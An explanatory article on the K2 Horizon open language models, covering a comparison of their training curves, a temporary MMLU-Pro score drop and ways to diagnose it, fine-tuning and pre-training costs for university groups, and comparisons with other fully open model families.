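The forecast has to be precise to be useful, because a 1% error in the curve gives a 1% error in the final loss, which may be as large as the difference between two designs. All four runs followed the same recipe, so they can't show how far a developer could depart from it before the curves separate.

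This comparison excludes the 0.9B because it trained on 5 trillion tokens, has a smaller vocabulary, and used a learning rate that fell during pre-training, which changes the shape of the curve. Its weight decay also follows a different pattern. In the other four models, τ (the speed at which old training fades) times the square root of tokens per parameter is between 2.6 and 2.9, while in the 0.9B it is about 1.6. The 0.9B's logs are public, so anyone can add its curve to the plot to see how much it differs.

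### The brief drop in MMLU-Pro

The 3.7B's brief 28-point drop on MMLU-Pro is another problem that outsiders could investigate. The K2 Team measured it 20,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens, into the first stage of mid-training. The test has about 12,000 questions, so chance can't explain a drop of that size.

There are at least three possible causes:

- The test itself went wrong, for example because of a damaged copy of the checkpoint or a wrong setting.
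- The model still knew the answers but wrote them in a form the scoring software could not read. Mid-training had just introduced conversations and agent records, which could have changed how it answers.
- The model temporarily got worse at the questions themselves. The learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak, high enough for large changes between checkpoints.

Repeating the test on the same checkpoint would show whether the first cause is responsible. To tell the other two apart, a researcher could skip the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. If the right option still gets the highest probability about as often as before, the knowledge is intact and only the format has changed.

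This plan depends on whether the affected checkpoint is among the 68 published ones. If it isn't, a group could continue training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, but without the original mid-training data it might not see the same drop. The 375B model had milder drops of this kind on two other tests during its last stage of mid-training, so researchers could also examine its checkpoints.

### What a university group can afford

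Most university groups could run and fine-tune all three models, but almost none could repeat the pre-training of the 3.7B or 7B model.

| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights in BF16 | 2.2 GB | 10 GB | 18 GB |
| Memory for adapter tuning, rank 16 | 2.4 GB | 11 GB | 19 GB |
| Memory for full fine-tuning | 17 GB | 81 GB | 144 GB |
| Full fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, in H200-hours | 6 | 23 | 38 |
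| Repeating pre-training, in H200-hours | 30,000 | 510,000 | 840,000 |
| Cost of repeating pre-training at $3 an hour | $90,000 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

The times are based on an assumed speed of 400 trillion useful operations a second for an H200, about 40% of its nominal maximum. They include attention and the output table, but not failed runs, mid-training or post-training.

For running the models, vLLM lists 3 GB for the 0.9B and 13 GB for the 3.7B.

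Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimizer that the K2 Team used, needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The working copy of the weight and its gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, take two bytes each. A more precise copy takes four bytes, and AdamW's two running averages together take eight. The 7B has nine billion weights, including its input and output tables.

Fine-tuning the 7B would take slightly more than the 141 GB of memory on a single H200, before counting working memory. The 3.7B fits easily on one H200, which supports MBZUAI's description of it as a "fine-tuning-friendly size". vLLM also recommends the 7B for fine-tuning, but a group would need at least two H200s or a memory-saving method.

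The usual method is adapter tuning, as in Uno's training, where only the added weights need gradients and running averages. A rank-16 adapter for the 7B model has about 44 million weights, and the whole model then fits on a 24 GB graphics card if the texts are short.

The large vocabulary increases the memory needed for training, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every position. For one passage of 8,192 tokens, these scores take 8.2 GB at four bytes each in the 3.7B and 7B models, but only 2.1 GB in the 0.9B. Software that calculates the loss in smaller pieces avoids storing all the scores at once.

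One server with eight H200s could repeat the 0.9B's pre-training in about five months, but would need seven years for the 3.7B and twelve for the 7B. However, the 0.9B is the least well documented of the three because the K2 Team has not published its data mix.

Smaller experiments are much more realistic. The team fitted the loss predictions in its data-mix study by training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 59 billion tokens. A run at those limits would take 400 to 500 H200-hours, or two to three days on the same server. A group could use two such runs to test whether Grouped RMSNorm makes training steadier, although some instabilities appear only in larger models or longer runs.

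### Other fully open small models

K2 Horizon is one of several fully open model families. Zingg and colleagues list OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Pythia from EleutherAI, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 and Lucie-7B. In 2025, Hugging Face released the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the Marin project released its 8-billion-parameter model, both with their training data and code.

Pythia is still better suited to some controlled experiments. EleutherAI trained its models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can compare many sizes at closely spaced points in training. K2 Horizon offers two pairs with wide gaps. But Pythia dates from 2023 and was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so researchers can't use it to study how a model learns to use tools or what happens after 20 trillion tokens.

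Olmo 3, released in 2025 in 7B and 32B sizes, is a closer alternative to the K2 Horizon models of the same sizes. The Allen Institute published its mid-training and post-training data and checkpoints from each stage, so it is the better choice for tracing a finished model's behaviour to a particular training example. K2 Horizon offers more synthetic pre-training data, a mixture-of-experts model to compare with a dense one, and small models built for long agentic tasks.

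The K2 Team's tables for its small models include no Olmo, SmolLM, Marin or Apertus model, so they don't show how the 7B model ranks among fully open models, even though it outscores Qwen3.5-9B on coding tasks. Eval360 is public and can also run other developers' models, so researchers could use it to test them all with the same prompts and output limits.

Outside researchers do not yet appear to have published a study based on K2 Horizon's checkpoints or training data. The technical report was less than a month old in early December 2026, and the community has so far mostly worked on converting and compressing the finished models.
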